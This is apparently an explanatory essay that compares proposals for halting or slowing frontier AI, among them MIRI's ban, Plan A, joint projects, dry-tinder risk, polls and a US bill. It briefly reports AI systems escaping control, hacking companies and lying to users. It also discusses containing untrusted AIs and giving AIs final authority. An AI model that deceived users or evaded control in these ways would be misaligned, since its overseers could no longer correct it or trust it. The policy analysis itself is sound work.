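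Officials could also keep a ban too long. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects companies to work hard to meet the conditions for relaxing a ban, whether or not this serves the conditions' purpose. But others might work just as hard to keep the ban after AI had become safe. The agency enforcing it would have an obvious reason to do so, since it exists for that purpose.

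The institutional argument also applies to the monitored project that MIRI includes among its conditions for lifting the ban, since that project would have eager scientists and impatient member countries too. MIRI can reply that the project's leaders would have reliable alignment methods by then, so approving a proposal would be much less dangerous. This is a good reply if those methods work, but the officials who judge them would be under the same pressure to approve. In its online notes, MIRI suggests enhancing the intelligence of adult humans as another way to prepare for superintelligence, though it doesn't ask supporters of the ban to agree with that.

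### One permitted builder

MIRI and the supporters of an exclusive project agree on more than their arguments suggest. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an international project would need a ban everywhere else to have enough time. MAGIC includes such a ban, with the same training limit as MIRI's and many of the same controls on chips. The objection that inspectors could never enforce MIRI's ban therefore applies almost equally to MAGIC.

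MAGIC's ban is looser than MIRI's in that it doesn't restrict research outside the project. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the cap as algorithms improved, but if MAGIC lasted for decades, it would probably also need research limits like MIRI's. The two plans would then differ mainly over whether one laboratory may continue developing advanced AI.

Supporters of a joint project can argue that it would make researchers less likely to join secret programs. A total ban would put many people who know how to build advanced AI out of that work, and anyone running a secret program would want to hire them. A joint project could offer them legal jobs, excellent equipment and colleagues from rival countries who would notice if they disappeared. Some of the most ambitious researchers might not be satisfied with the safety research and narrow applications that MIRI's agreement allows.

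A joint project might also discourage secret racing. A country that receives part of the benefits has less reason to cheat, and a small secret project would have trouble catching up with one that has most of the world's chips and talent. Miotti and Wasil (2023) expect in *Taking control* that with a global cap on computing power, MAGIC could do its research without a race. But Brundage concedes that being ahead may not help against some capabilities, such as the ability to design biological weapons. If MIRI is right, superintelligence is the extreme case, because a cheater who came second could still kill everyone. The project would also keep producing better models and methods that spies could steal, while under a total ban there would be far fewer to steal.

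The best reason for a joint project is that it could provide an orderly way out of the ban. If the world ever decides to build superintelligence, an institution with tested security, experienced staff and settled voting rules seems a safer choice than whatever two governments could set up in a hurry. This doesn't answer Ball's fear of a sanctioned builder with a monopoly, but countries would at least have had years to limit its power.

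Finke is more doubtful about making such a project a condition for ending a ban. It is easy to check that a project exists, but its existence only indirectly makes AI safer, and the project would still have to decide when to build more advanced AI. Governments might never create a body that could become more powerful than they are. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the ban in force by refusing. Finke recommends a five-year ban, during which a new organization would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the countries couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the ban by two years or end it.

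One compromise would be to take Brundage's first two steps under a ban like MIRI's. The joint institution would work on security and alignment and would train nothing above the limit. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if other kinds of cooperation fail, and note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The compromise would keep many of the researchers employed and prepare a way out of the ban, although they would have only fairly weak models to study. Since the institution couldn't build anything dangerous, its leaders would have far fewer proposals to refuse. Brundage's third step, taking AI well beyond human level, would still need permission from Washington and Beijing.

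## A negotiated slowdown instead of a shutdown

Plan A is the closest alternative to MIRI's ban. Both start from an agreement between the United States and China and depend on finding the world's AI chips, inspecting data centers and threatening force against violators. But under Plan A, companies would keep building more capable AI, below a ceiling that the two governments raise together, and would reach superintelligence around 2040.

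The AI Futures Project recommends the plan but doesn't expect events to go this way. The six authors, who include Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Ryan Greenblatt, subtitled their launch post "The least bad plan we currently know of". They wrote the plan as a year-by-year story because they think most AI policies turn out to be unworkable once somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

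### How the plan would unfold

In the story, the deal comes in 2029. Several alarming AI releases convince the US government that it has lost control of the situation, but its analysts warn that China will pull ahead if America slows down alone. So the president proposes joint regulation, and China accepts. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that Chinese leaders might accept because they have many of the same fears and are losing the race, so an enforced tie would be better than the result they expect.

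The deal would be hard to sell in Washington because it would give China access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that these are the concessions American politicians are least likely to make. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both are trying to cheat. It begins with chips:

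1. **New chips.** Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all in the United States, China or places that depend on one of the two. The governments order these factories to sell only to licensed customers, and both send inspectors.
2. **Existing chips.** Most are in enormous data centers that nobody could hide. Inspectors trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as NVIDIA. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would find 98.5% of all chips.
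3. **Audited data centers.** Both countries move their chips to licensed sites, where each can check what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment isn't ready, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years to develop.

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek then keep training and selling models at these sites. They must publish their research, and an international Consortium decides which of the published algorithms are too dangerous to use. No model may exceed the shared capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. Other countries get access to the AIs and a share of the wealth if they follow the rules, but they have no real vote.

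One post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. This gap is serious because the two governments would have to agree repeatedly on how far to raise the ceiling. MIRI's model agreement at least specifies who must approve a change.

In the mid-2030s the ceiling reaches the level of the best human experts, and both countries stop there. Vast numbers of AIs at that level work on alignment, and others work on medicine, the economy and almost everything else. The plan relies on containing the AIs while they work and does not assume that they are fully trustworthy.

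Around 2040, if the alignment work has succeeded, governments hand what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" to aligned AIs. Human leaders still make everyday policy, but the AIs get the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, so that no person can wreck the arrangement with a coup or a war. The AIs then start building superintelligence. In the story they do this quickly, mostly for the sake of the plot, but Alexander would let them take until 2100 if they needed it.

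Under the plan, the economy roughly doubles every year, as Rodriguez and Cox note in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Each American receives a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Alexander cheerfully calls this part a pleasant fantasy. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz thinks the economic forecasts are too optimistic but that the plan would survive much slower growth. The plan does need some growth, because the benefits are supposed to keep voters in favor of the deal.

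The story assumes that, without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, but by November 2026 forecasters at the same organization expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, a deal in 2029 would come too late, and the countries would have to start developing the monitoring equipment now.

Diplomacy has only just begun. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on 20 November, a day after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. The word "guardrails" could mean almost anything, and joint control of the chip factories would be a far larger step than what Trump described.

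### Plans A, B, C, D and S

The letter comes from a list that Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, published in October 2025. He sorted plans by how much political will they need, and so by how much time they leave for safety work. The AI Futures Project adapted the list and also considered Plan S, for shutdown:

| Plan | What happens | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down | About 10 years |
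| B | The US government protects the American lead, if necessary by sabotaging Chinese projects | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company uses up its own lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Companies race and take few precautions | Very little |
| S | Countries shut down the development of more capable AI | As long as the agreement holds |

The times for the first three plans are Greenblatt's. Plan C is much like the surgical pause, and Plan B resembles MAIM, except that the United States uses sabotage to gain time for its own project. Mowshowitz thinks the world is still mostly on Plan D.

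Greenblatt's list is useful because it separates the question of which plan is best from what to do when that plan is out of reach. A safety researcher at a company that refuses to slow down needs a version of Plan D, whatever they think of Plan A. Plan S doesn't fit the scale so neatly. It would take at least as much political will as Plan A, but *AI 2040* expresses sympathy for it and rejects it on the grounds that it would be hard to get support for and wouldn't last.

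### Why its authors reject a shutdown

Alexander's main worry about going too slowly is that the deal would collapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, by his count. If governments try to halt AI progress for fifty years, he expects the agreement to fail and the race to resume where it left off. He therefore thinks they should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two.

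*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A gives its own deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If a ban faced the same risk every decade, its chance of avoiding both outcomes for thirty years would be 0.52³, or about 14%.

That calculation is probably too gloomy for a ban that survives its first decade, because governments would by then have working inspections and some practice at settling disputes. Alexander's examples also cover only some of the relevant agreements. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and most countries have kept to it, although North Korea left. But even if the true figure is two or three times 14%, nobody should count on an agreement lasting several decades.

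The two agreements would also leave the world in different positions if they failed. If MIRI's ban collapsed after ten years, the world would have AI models from about the time the ban began. If Plan A collapsed in 2037, it would have AIs as capable as the best human experts, far more chips, and dozens of companies able to use them. A shutdown has more years in which to fail, but a failure would probably be less dangerous.

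There is also a reason for haste in that, as chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI may eventually need only the equipment of a university department. Alexander thinks governments could slow this trend with few drawbacks, but could stop it only with measures that look authoritarian or by holding back the whole economy. MIRI accepts more of these drawbacks and would restrict the research itself.

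Public support for a shutdown might also fade, because people would give up cures and higher incomes year after year to avoid a disaster they never see. Plan A gives them some of these benefits during the slowdown, while MIRI's ban offers them only existing AI and narrow tools.

Alexander adds a point that the plan's main text leaves out. Advanced AI might help prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics, so delaying it adds to other risks. If those dangers carried a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe as bad as losing control of AI, a thirty-year delay would add about three percentage points of risk. The delay would be worthwhile to someone who thinks it lowers the risk from AI from 90% to 45%, but not to someone who thinks it lowers that risk from 5% to 3%. Alexander guesses that this argument alone would justify a delay of decades, though not centuries.

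### What 150,000 hidden chips could do

If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents (a round number for illustration), inspectors who found 98.5% of them would still miss 150,000.

Someone with all of these chips in one place could reach the ban's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two hours and 10²⁶ in about eight days. In a year they could perform 4.7 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly 1,200 times what it took to train DeepSeek-R1. In practice the owner would have to split the chips among several sites, power them without attracting attention, and hire researchers who could keep a secret for years.

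Even 98.5% may be optimistic, because it relies partly on sales records, which smugglers falsify. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces how restricted NVIDIA chips still reach China through university purchases and Southeast Asia, after years of American export controls. The investigation includes a $4.6 billion chip importer. If that is the value of the chips it imported, then at 2025 prices of about $31,000 per H100, it handled the equivalent of 147,000 H100s, almost exactly the number in this example. Nothing shows that all of those chips went missing, but a single well-connected importer could clearly affect the estimate.

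According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculated that a secret project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly design better AIs. In the Plan A story, the AI Futures Project gives such a project an under 10% chance of staying hidden and moving fast enough, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A commenter on its blog disagreed, arguing that China might value the deal simply for slowing America down and could run a secret project at little extra risk.

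A decade is long enough for Plan A, which is nearly over by then. A thirty-year ban would give the same covert project another two decades to work. This is the hardest objection to MIRI's proposal to answer, because better inspections would only partly solve the problem. Finding 99.5% of the chips would still leave 50,000 undetected.

How quickly the hidden chips become dangerous depends largely on how fast algorithms improve. The hidden chips make up one sixty-seventh of the total. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, then in less than four years the hidden chips could do what all 10 million could do at the start. If it fell by a factor of only 1.2, reaching that point would take about 23 years. The AI Futures Project's estimate is longer than the first figure because it concerns a secret project, which can't match the rate of progress of an entire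 industry.

MIRI's research limits are meant to bring the world closer to the slower rate. If nobody may publish better training methods, the people running the secret project have to discover them themselves, with few colleagues and little computing power to spare for experiments. Plan A, by contrast, requires companies to publish everything, so a secret project could read the latest methods, apart from those that work only at a very large scale.

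On the other hand, a secret project would matter more under a ban. Under Plan A, it would compete with legal projects that have most of the world's chips and keep improving their AIs, so it would probably stay behind. Under a ban, legal models would stop improving, so a secret project with 150,000 chips would be the most advanced in the world, and no other country would have comparable AI to defend itself with.

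The research limits would provide more time, perhaps a lot, but only if they were also effective against people who are already breaking the law. MIRI could make its ban last longer by requiring chip factories to be dismantled, which Scher and colleagues considered and rejected. Anyone hiding chips would then have trouble replacing them as they wore out.

### The dry-tinder objection

Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts the basic logic of Plan A but thinks the plan could make a failure much worse. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares it to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with wooden buildings from which to study the fire, with the wood representing computing power.

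Plan A holds back software progress from about 2030 and lets AI improve mainly through more hardware. By Davidson's reading of its figures, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 25 times (5²) faster than without a deal, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. In 2040 it would be about 600 times (5⁴) faster and take less than a day.

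This is a severe case of compute overhang. Software makes it worse, because a country that broke the deal could immediately use every published algorithm the Consortium had forbidden. A growing number of companies and countries would also be able to set off an intelligence explosion, and each would have reason to worry that another might move first and be unbeatable within a week.

How much this matters depends on the starting risk. If an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up can hardly make things worse. If the risk without a deal is 10%, partly because a shortage of compute would keep progress gradual, Plan A might create a new danger.

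The AI Futures Project knew about the problem, which Davidson had raised in comments on a draft. Its answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of MAIM in which both sides deliberately make their data centers easy to destroy. The United States would build nearly all of its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from the other country. If either side cheated, the other would cut off the permission and destroy the data centers.

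Davidson doubts that this would work. If detecting cheating takes days, the explosion may be over by then, or the cheating country may have copied its new models somewhere safe. It might also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to guard its sites. If a third power such as Europe caught up, some of its data centers might be within reach of China but not of the United States, which would then have to trust China to act.

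Davidson's biggest doubt is whether governments would be willing to enforce the deal. Unlike under MAD, fear of retaliation would protect the country that cheated. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centers knowing that it would lose its own in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, because otherwise the United States could soon rebuild. By the late 2030s, these targets would make up most of both countries' economies. A president asked to approve such an attack over an ambiguous alarm might well wait a few days, which could be too long. Davidson suggests leaving the decision to highly reliable AI systems as the overhang grows, but governments would first need to trust an AI to launch strikes without human approval.

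Davidson also worries about how much Plan A would help China. Before the deal, the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, and by 2040 it has less than twice as much. If the deal then failed and a race began, China would be far better placed to win it.

The alternative would be to stop building data centers and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. Less hardware would then accumulate that could later drive rapid progress. The countries could also add chips later if software turned out to be the riskier route, whereas few would agree to destroy chips they already had. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that large models reasoning in plain language may be safer than small ones whose reasoning nobody can read. Davidson leans toward beginning with software but isn't sure.

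Larsen seems open to this. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, he writes that a version of the plan could answer the objection by limiting compute instead of algorithms, and that this would also be easier to enforce. That version would be considerably closer to MIRI's ban, though it would still allow progress. MIRI's agreement would also let some tinder pile up, but the models on its monitored sites would be much weaker, and more of the forbidden algorithms would remain undiscovered.

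### Could Plan A turn into a shutdown?

Set beside the ban, Plan A looks like this:

| | Plan A | MIRI's model agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the halt? | The US and China make a deal | Countries adopt the agreement |
| What does it cover? | AI above a shared ceiling, chips outside audited sites, the most dangerous algorithms | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, large unmonitored clusters, some research |
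| What ends it? | The ceiling rises in steps, and superintelligence follows once alignment works | No end date; the US and China must agree |
| What enforces it? | Audits, and the threat to destroy a cheat's data centers | Inspections, sanctions, force as a last resort |
| What may people keep building? | Anything below the ceiling | Small models, approved medium-sized ones, narrow applications |

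In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares calls the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. But he doubts that it would work as written, because he thinks people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would be to give up on reaching superintelligence by anything like modern methods, and he expects people to push on regardless. But the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he thinks "has a shot".

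Kokotajlo doesn't think Plan A is safe either. Rodriguez and Cox report that he sees roughly a 15% chance of catastrophe even if governments carry it out. He and Soares disagree mainly about whether expert-level AIs can solve alignment and whether humans could tell if they had.

Soares's hope has some basis, because a government that had joined Plan A would already have the inspectors, chip registers and audited data centers that a shutdown needs. To switch to a shutdown, the two governments would only have to stop raising the ceiling. Greenblatt similarly argues that the verification and openness at the plan's core would be valuable even if the plan were carried out badly or only in part.

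But they would find this harder every year. By the mid-2030s, millions of people might be living on AI-funded dividends, and the warning signs would probably be ambiguous. The AIs themselves would be advising on whether to continue. A government that wanted to keep the option of a shutdown would do better to agree in the first few years on what evidence would make it stop.

Raymond Arnold, who works on the forum LessWrong, has argued that a shutdown is simpler than a controlled takeoff like Plan A. Both need inspections, but a controlled takeoff demands much more of officials, who must keep deciding what is safe to build next while companies argue that their own projects are harmless. Under a shutdown, officials would refuse nearly all such projects.

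Recent work by Dean and Larsen (2026), who helped write Plan A, supports him. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they propose that AI companies log everything their chips do, so that auditors can measure what share of the computing goes into making AI more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts this share from 66% to 20%. They concede that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

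If 6% of the work on the 9.85 million declared chips went unnoticed, that would be the work of about 590,000 chips, four times as many as the hidden ones. Plan A's special monitoring equipment might do better than these company logs, but auditors would still have to separate forbidden research from permitted research on the same machines. MIRI's inspectors would have a somewhat easier job because they would mostly be looking for any large training run, though they too would have to decide which research is forbidden.

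One answer to Arnold is that a simple rule is not much use if it has to last too long. According to Mowshowitz, Arnold himself considers how long a deal would hold important in choosing between the two kinds of plan. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought political momentum now favored Plan S and found a handover to AIs in barely over a decade abhorrent. Another replied that no deal against all AI progress could last for millennia, and that when it broke down, the world would face the same choices again with a stronger China. MIRI is asking for decades, not millennia, so the reply overstates the problem.

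Plan A would also provide far more help with alignment than a shutdown would. Alexander imagines AIs doing tens of billions of researcher-years of work, while a shutdown would leave the problem mostly to humans with weaker tools. The AIs' work would be of little use if Soares is right that nobody could tell their good answers from bad ones. If he is wrong, a shutdown would give up the quickest way to reach the point where it could safely be lifted.

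Finally, a temporary shutdown only postpones the decisions that make Plan A complicated. Governments would later make them with decades more alignment research, but probably also with better algorithms available, more countries able to build AI, and no officials who had supervised a frontier training run.

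## What critics mean by a workable proposal

Critics call both MIRI's ban and Plan A unworkable, but they don't always mean the same thing by it. There are at least four separate tests:

1. **Adoption.** Would enough governments agree to the proposal?
2. **Detection.** If a country broke it, would the others find out in time?
3. **Durability.** Would it last as long as it needs to?
4. **Prevention.** If everyone obeyed it for that long, would it prevent the disaster?

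Suppose the United States and China banned all training runs above 10²⁹ FLOP, a hundred thousand times MIRI's limit. A company with 100,000 H100s would need about 32 years to reach that limit, so few companies would lobby against the treaty. Breaking the limit within six months would take more than six million H100s, which would be almost impossible to hide. Countries would have little reason to leave for at least some years, because the treaty would barely restrict them. It would do well on the first three tests. But if training a superintelligence takes only 10²⁸ FLOP, a company could build one while every country obeyed the treaty.

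MIRI starts from the fourth test. Scher and colleagues set out to describe a plan that "could actually prevent the development of ASI" before considering how to get it adopted. Many critics start from the first test. Scher and colleagues say that American and Chinese leaders would find the will to adopt the agreement if they understood the danger, but that doesn't help a critic who doubts that anyone can convince those leaders. MIRI, in turn, objects to critics who recommend an easier plan without showing that it would work.

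### Would governments adopt the ban?

Clara Collier reviewed MIRI's book in *More Was Possible*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. She writes that the AI safety mainstream thinks governments couldn't carry out MIRI's policies, and that the policies would wreck the economy if they did. The journalist Steven Levy wrote in Wired that he found the book's plans for preventing disaster even less probable than the disaster itself.

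The economic complaint needs some qualification, because people could keep using existing AI under the model agreement, so the main loss would be future growth. But investors have already paid for that growth, and Scher and colleagues expect the agreement to hurt financial markets as well as the AI industry.

MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, conceded to a Canadian parliamentary committee that governments are not ready: "we certainly don't have the political will to do anything like that" (openparliament.ca). He asked governments to build the "off-switch" that MIRI had proposed in its research agenda, and stressed that building it would not shut down AI development.

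Governments are much more likely to grant that request than to adopt the ban. But granting it would not help meet the fourth test until somebody uses the switch.

### Would countries catch cheats, and would the ban last?

Scher and colleagues think the research restrictions are enforceable partly because so few people can do the research, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. They would also check the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows. An unfamiliar method in one of these runs would probably mean that someone had done forbidden research.

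This estimate dates from 2025. As AI systems take over more of the work, a secret project will need fewer human experts, and inspectors can't interview an AI they don't know about.

Scott Alexander expects a shutdown lasting many decades to collapse, and prefers Plan A. In its online notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI offers a more hopeful precedent, the absence of large-scale nuclear war in the more than eighty years since the atomic bomb was invented. MIRI thinks eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough".

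Comparing the ban to nuclear non-proliferation makes it look more workable than it is. The world has survived the spread of nuclear weapons to nine countries, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single failure of the ban would lead to human extinction.

Scher and colleagues are more guarded than the notes. They admit that the agreement might fail because of a country outside it or a member's secret project. World leaders might then have to choose between letting the secret project succeed and abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Good detection could therefore end the ban sooner if it exposed cheating that nobody was willing to punish.

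### Would the ban prevent the disaster, and would anything else?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, agrees that superintelligence is dangerous but rejects the proposed ban. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* recommends the first two parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the best available explanation of the basic risk for general readers, but calls the last part, which contains the recommendations, "pretty bad". Shlegeris expects many opportunities to reduce the risk on the way to superintelligence and wants most of the effort to go into using them. His position requires only that less demanding measures could also work, even if a ban that held would succeed.

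The philosopher William MacAskill holds a similar view. He puts the risk from an AI takeover at perhaps 1% to 40% and favors a "kitchen sink" approach of trying many measures at once and keeping the option of slowing down later. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accused him of putting all of humanity's eggs in one basket. He answered that this describes MIRI better, since it stakes so much on a single remedy.

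The two sides also disagreed about what was in dispute. According to the reply, nobody should be more than 90% confident that all will go well, so a race to superintelligence has at least a 10% chance of ending in ruin. MacAskill said he had never disputed that minimum, only the book's much higher estimate. He knew of nobody who put the risk at 10% and thought that only a global moratorium could reduce it. Scher and colleagues come close to that position, since they call preventing superintelligence "the only acceptable solution" even at a 10% risk.

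Some invented numbers show why MacAskill and MIRI can look at the same options and rank them differently. Compare the ban with a law that requires outside testing of new models:

| | Chance of adoption | Chance it holds | Share of the risk removed if it holds | Expected share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ban | 2% | 50% | 80% | 0.8% |
| Testing law, if testing helps somewhat | 60% | 80% | 5% | 2.4% |
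| Testing law, if testing barely helps | 60% | 80% | 0.5% | 0.24% |

The last column is the product of the other three. The testing law is three times as valuable as the ban in one case and less than a third as valuable in the other, though it is equally popular in both. This disagreement is about how much weak measures help with alignment, so more evidence about politics wouldn't settle it. The 2% could also change. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a bestseller to raise it, and passing a testing law might make a ban easier later or persuade politicians that they had dealt with the problem.

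Some reviewers don't accept that there is a disaster to prevent. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the book "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress". Jacob Aron wrote in New Scientist that the argument was fatally flawed and that the effort would be better spent on problems such as climate change. These critics think any ban would be a pure loss, however well enforced, and see no need for an alternative.

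The most unusual complaint is that MIRI asks for too little. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* compares the book to a passionate warning that drug cartels are about to fight a war on your street, followed by a plea for the homeowners' association to condemn violence. When a commenter asked for a better solution, the reviewer had none. The reviewer suggested that measures on the scale of the threat might include a world government that bans AI, or a worldwide hunt for anyone who knows how to build it and refuses to stop, but didn't expect either to work.

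The analogy is unfair to the treaty, which lets countries bomb a data center as a last resort. Another commenter pointed out that a few great powers were unlikely to agree to destroy any data center they couldn't monitor, but that such an agreement would be vastly easier to reach than a world government. Still, Collier's mainstream critics think the ban is too drastic for governments to adopt, and this reviewer thinks it is too weak to save anyone. If both views are right, no treaty can pass the first and fourth tests together.

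### The power it would give governments

A ban could pass all four tests and still do great harm. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse several parts of their agreement, including the centralization of computing, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. An official who controls access to every large data center could refuse computing power to a political opponent. A government could also use its list of scientists to interview about forbidden research to intimidate them. Belrose feared that a global pause could end in permanent tyranny, and Ball fears that an approved monopoly might follow a prohibition.

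Scher and colleagues reply that the present course could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence, and that nobody else might ever be able to take that control back. The ban would give the world time to set up better institutions first.

Scher and colleagues add that many of the powers involved are not new. The US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. It also controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts what nuclear researchers may publish. To limit abuse, Scher and colleagues suggest defining the powers narrowly, making their use transparent and sharing control among several countries.

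Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with one to ten people assumes the superintelligence is aligned. MIRI doesn't think anyone can align one with present methods, and if MIRI is right, those few people would die with everyone else. The reply is therefore meant for readers who are more optimistic about alignment. It is a fairly good argument for them, because anyone who expects aligned superintelligence soon should worry about who will own it.

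The reply is less convincing to someone who thinks superintelligence is far away, because that person would be accepting new government powers today to prevent a private monopoly that might not appear for decades. The reply also compares the ban only with the present course, and not with other proposals that would avoid a monopoly. Forethought's joint project would divide votes among nine founding countries, and Plan A would keep dozens of companies in business.

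The proposed safeguards would also do little to stop a government from abusing its own researchers. Shared control would stop the United States from secretly loosening the ban, because China would object. But China would have no particular reason to object if American officials harassed American researchers, and the United States would have little leverage over how China treated its own. Courts, journalists and elections within each country would have to protect researchers from such abuse, and that protection is far weaker in China.

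### What American voters want

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its results, published in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), depend heavily on what each question offers as the alternative:

| What voters considered | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on AI more powerful than today's | Standards, 66% to 21% |
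| A temporary ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% to 17% |
| Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they can control it | 82% agree |

The margin of error is 4.2 percentage points, so sampling error doesn't explain any of these majorities. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes that most voters want measures to make deployment safe, rather than an outright ban or unregulated development.

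That fairly summarizes the second question, the one closest to MIRI's proposal. But the question described the standards as measures that would address extreme risks, including AI evading human control. MIRI's central argument is that nobody knows how to do this for a superintelligence. Voters chose between a ban and standards they had reason to assume would work, so the result is weak evidence of what they would want if the standards didn't work.

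The 82% figure is evidence to the contrary, because a rule that companies must show they can control smarter-than-human AI before building it would amount to a ban if none of them could. The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) had similarly found that just under two-thirds of adults favored an immediate pause until safety is proven. Many voters seem to dislike the word "ban" more than the effect of one. But 82% probably overstates the support, since people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody presents the case against it.

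The institute's question about data centers shows how much support for a ban depends on the alternative. When the alternative was a local data center built without any rules specific to AI, 57% of respondents supported a ban. Support fell to 38% when the alternative was a data center with safeguards.

None of these results measures support for MIRI's limits. The policy in the second question would let companies keep building models as powerful as today's, whereas MIRI's proposal would forbid training another GPT-4 and would restrict research. The published questions don't cover whether voters would accept slower medical progress or a military strike on a foreign data center. The polls also cover only one of the two countries that would have to sign.

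### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, brought a ban before Congress. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, combine a permanent ban with a temporary pause:

| | Permanent ban | Temporary pause |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the halt? | The law takes effect | The law takes effect |
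| What does it cover? | Superintelligence, and AI with certain "precursor" traits | Development of the most advanced AI |
| What ends it? | Only a new law | A new federal department has rules and a review process in place |
| What enforces it? | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies | The same penalties |
| What may people keep building? | Other AI, with federal approval for advanced systems | Less advanced AI |

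The bill is stricter than MIRI's ban in that it would forbid superintelligence forever, while MIRI wants it eventually. But it is looser about training, because companies could apply to build models far above MIRI's limit once the new department had written its rules. The bill would also apply only in the United States at first. It directs the country to seek international agreements and use export controls, but American companies would be losing their lead until other countries joined.

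The definition of superintelligence is a problem. The sponsors' earlier summary covers any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording could cover AGI and perhaps some existing models. The bill itself appeared on 23 September, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described its threshold as exceeding human cognitive ability. Both versions also cover AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

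The precursor traits are even broader. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits.

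This is a good objection. Leading models were already lying to users in 2025, and the sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), cites AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that escaped control and hacked other companies. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but taken literally, the list of traits could outlaw chatbots that MIRI's agreement would let people keep using.

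Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposes the Sanders-Casar bill because he objects to a permanent, unilateral ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, and wants a federal AI agency. MIRI's proposed ban is neither permanent nor unilateral, though he might well object to its research restrictions.

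Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer. The Alliance for Secure AI, which has called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Reason reports that by November Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

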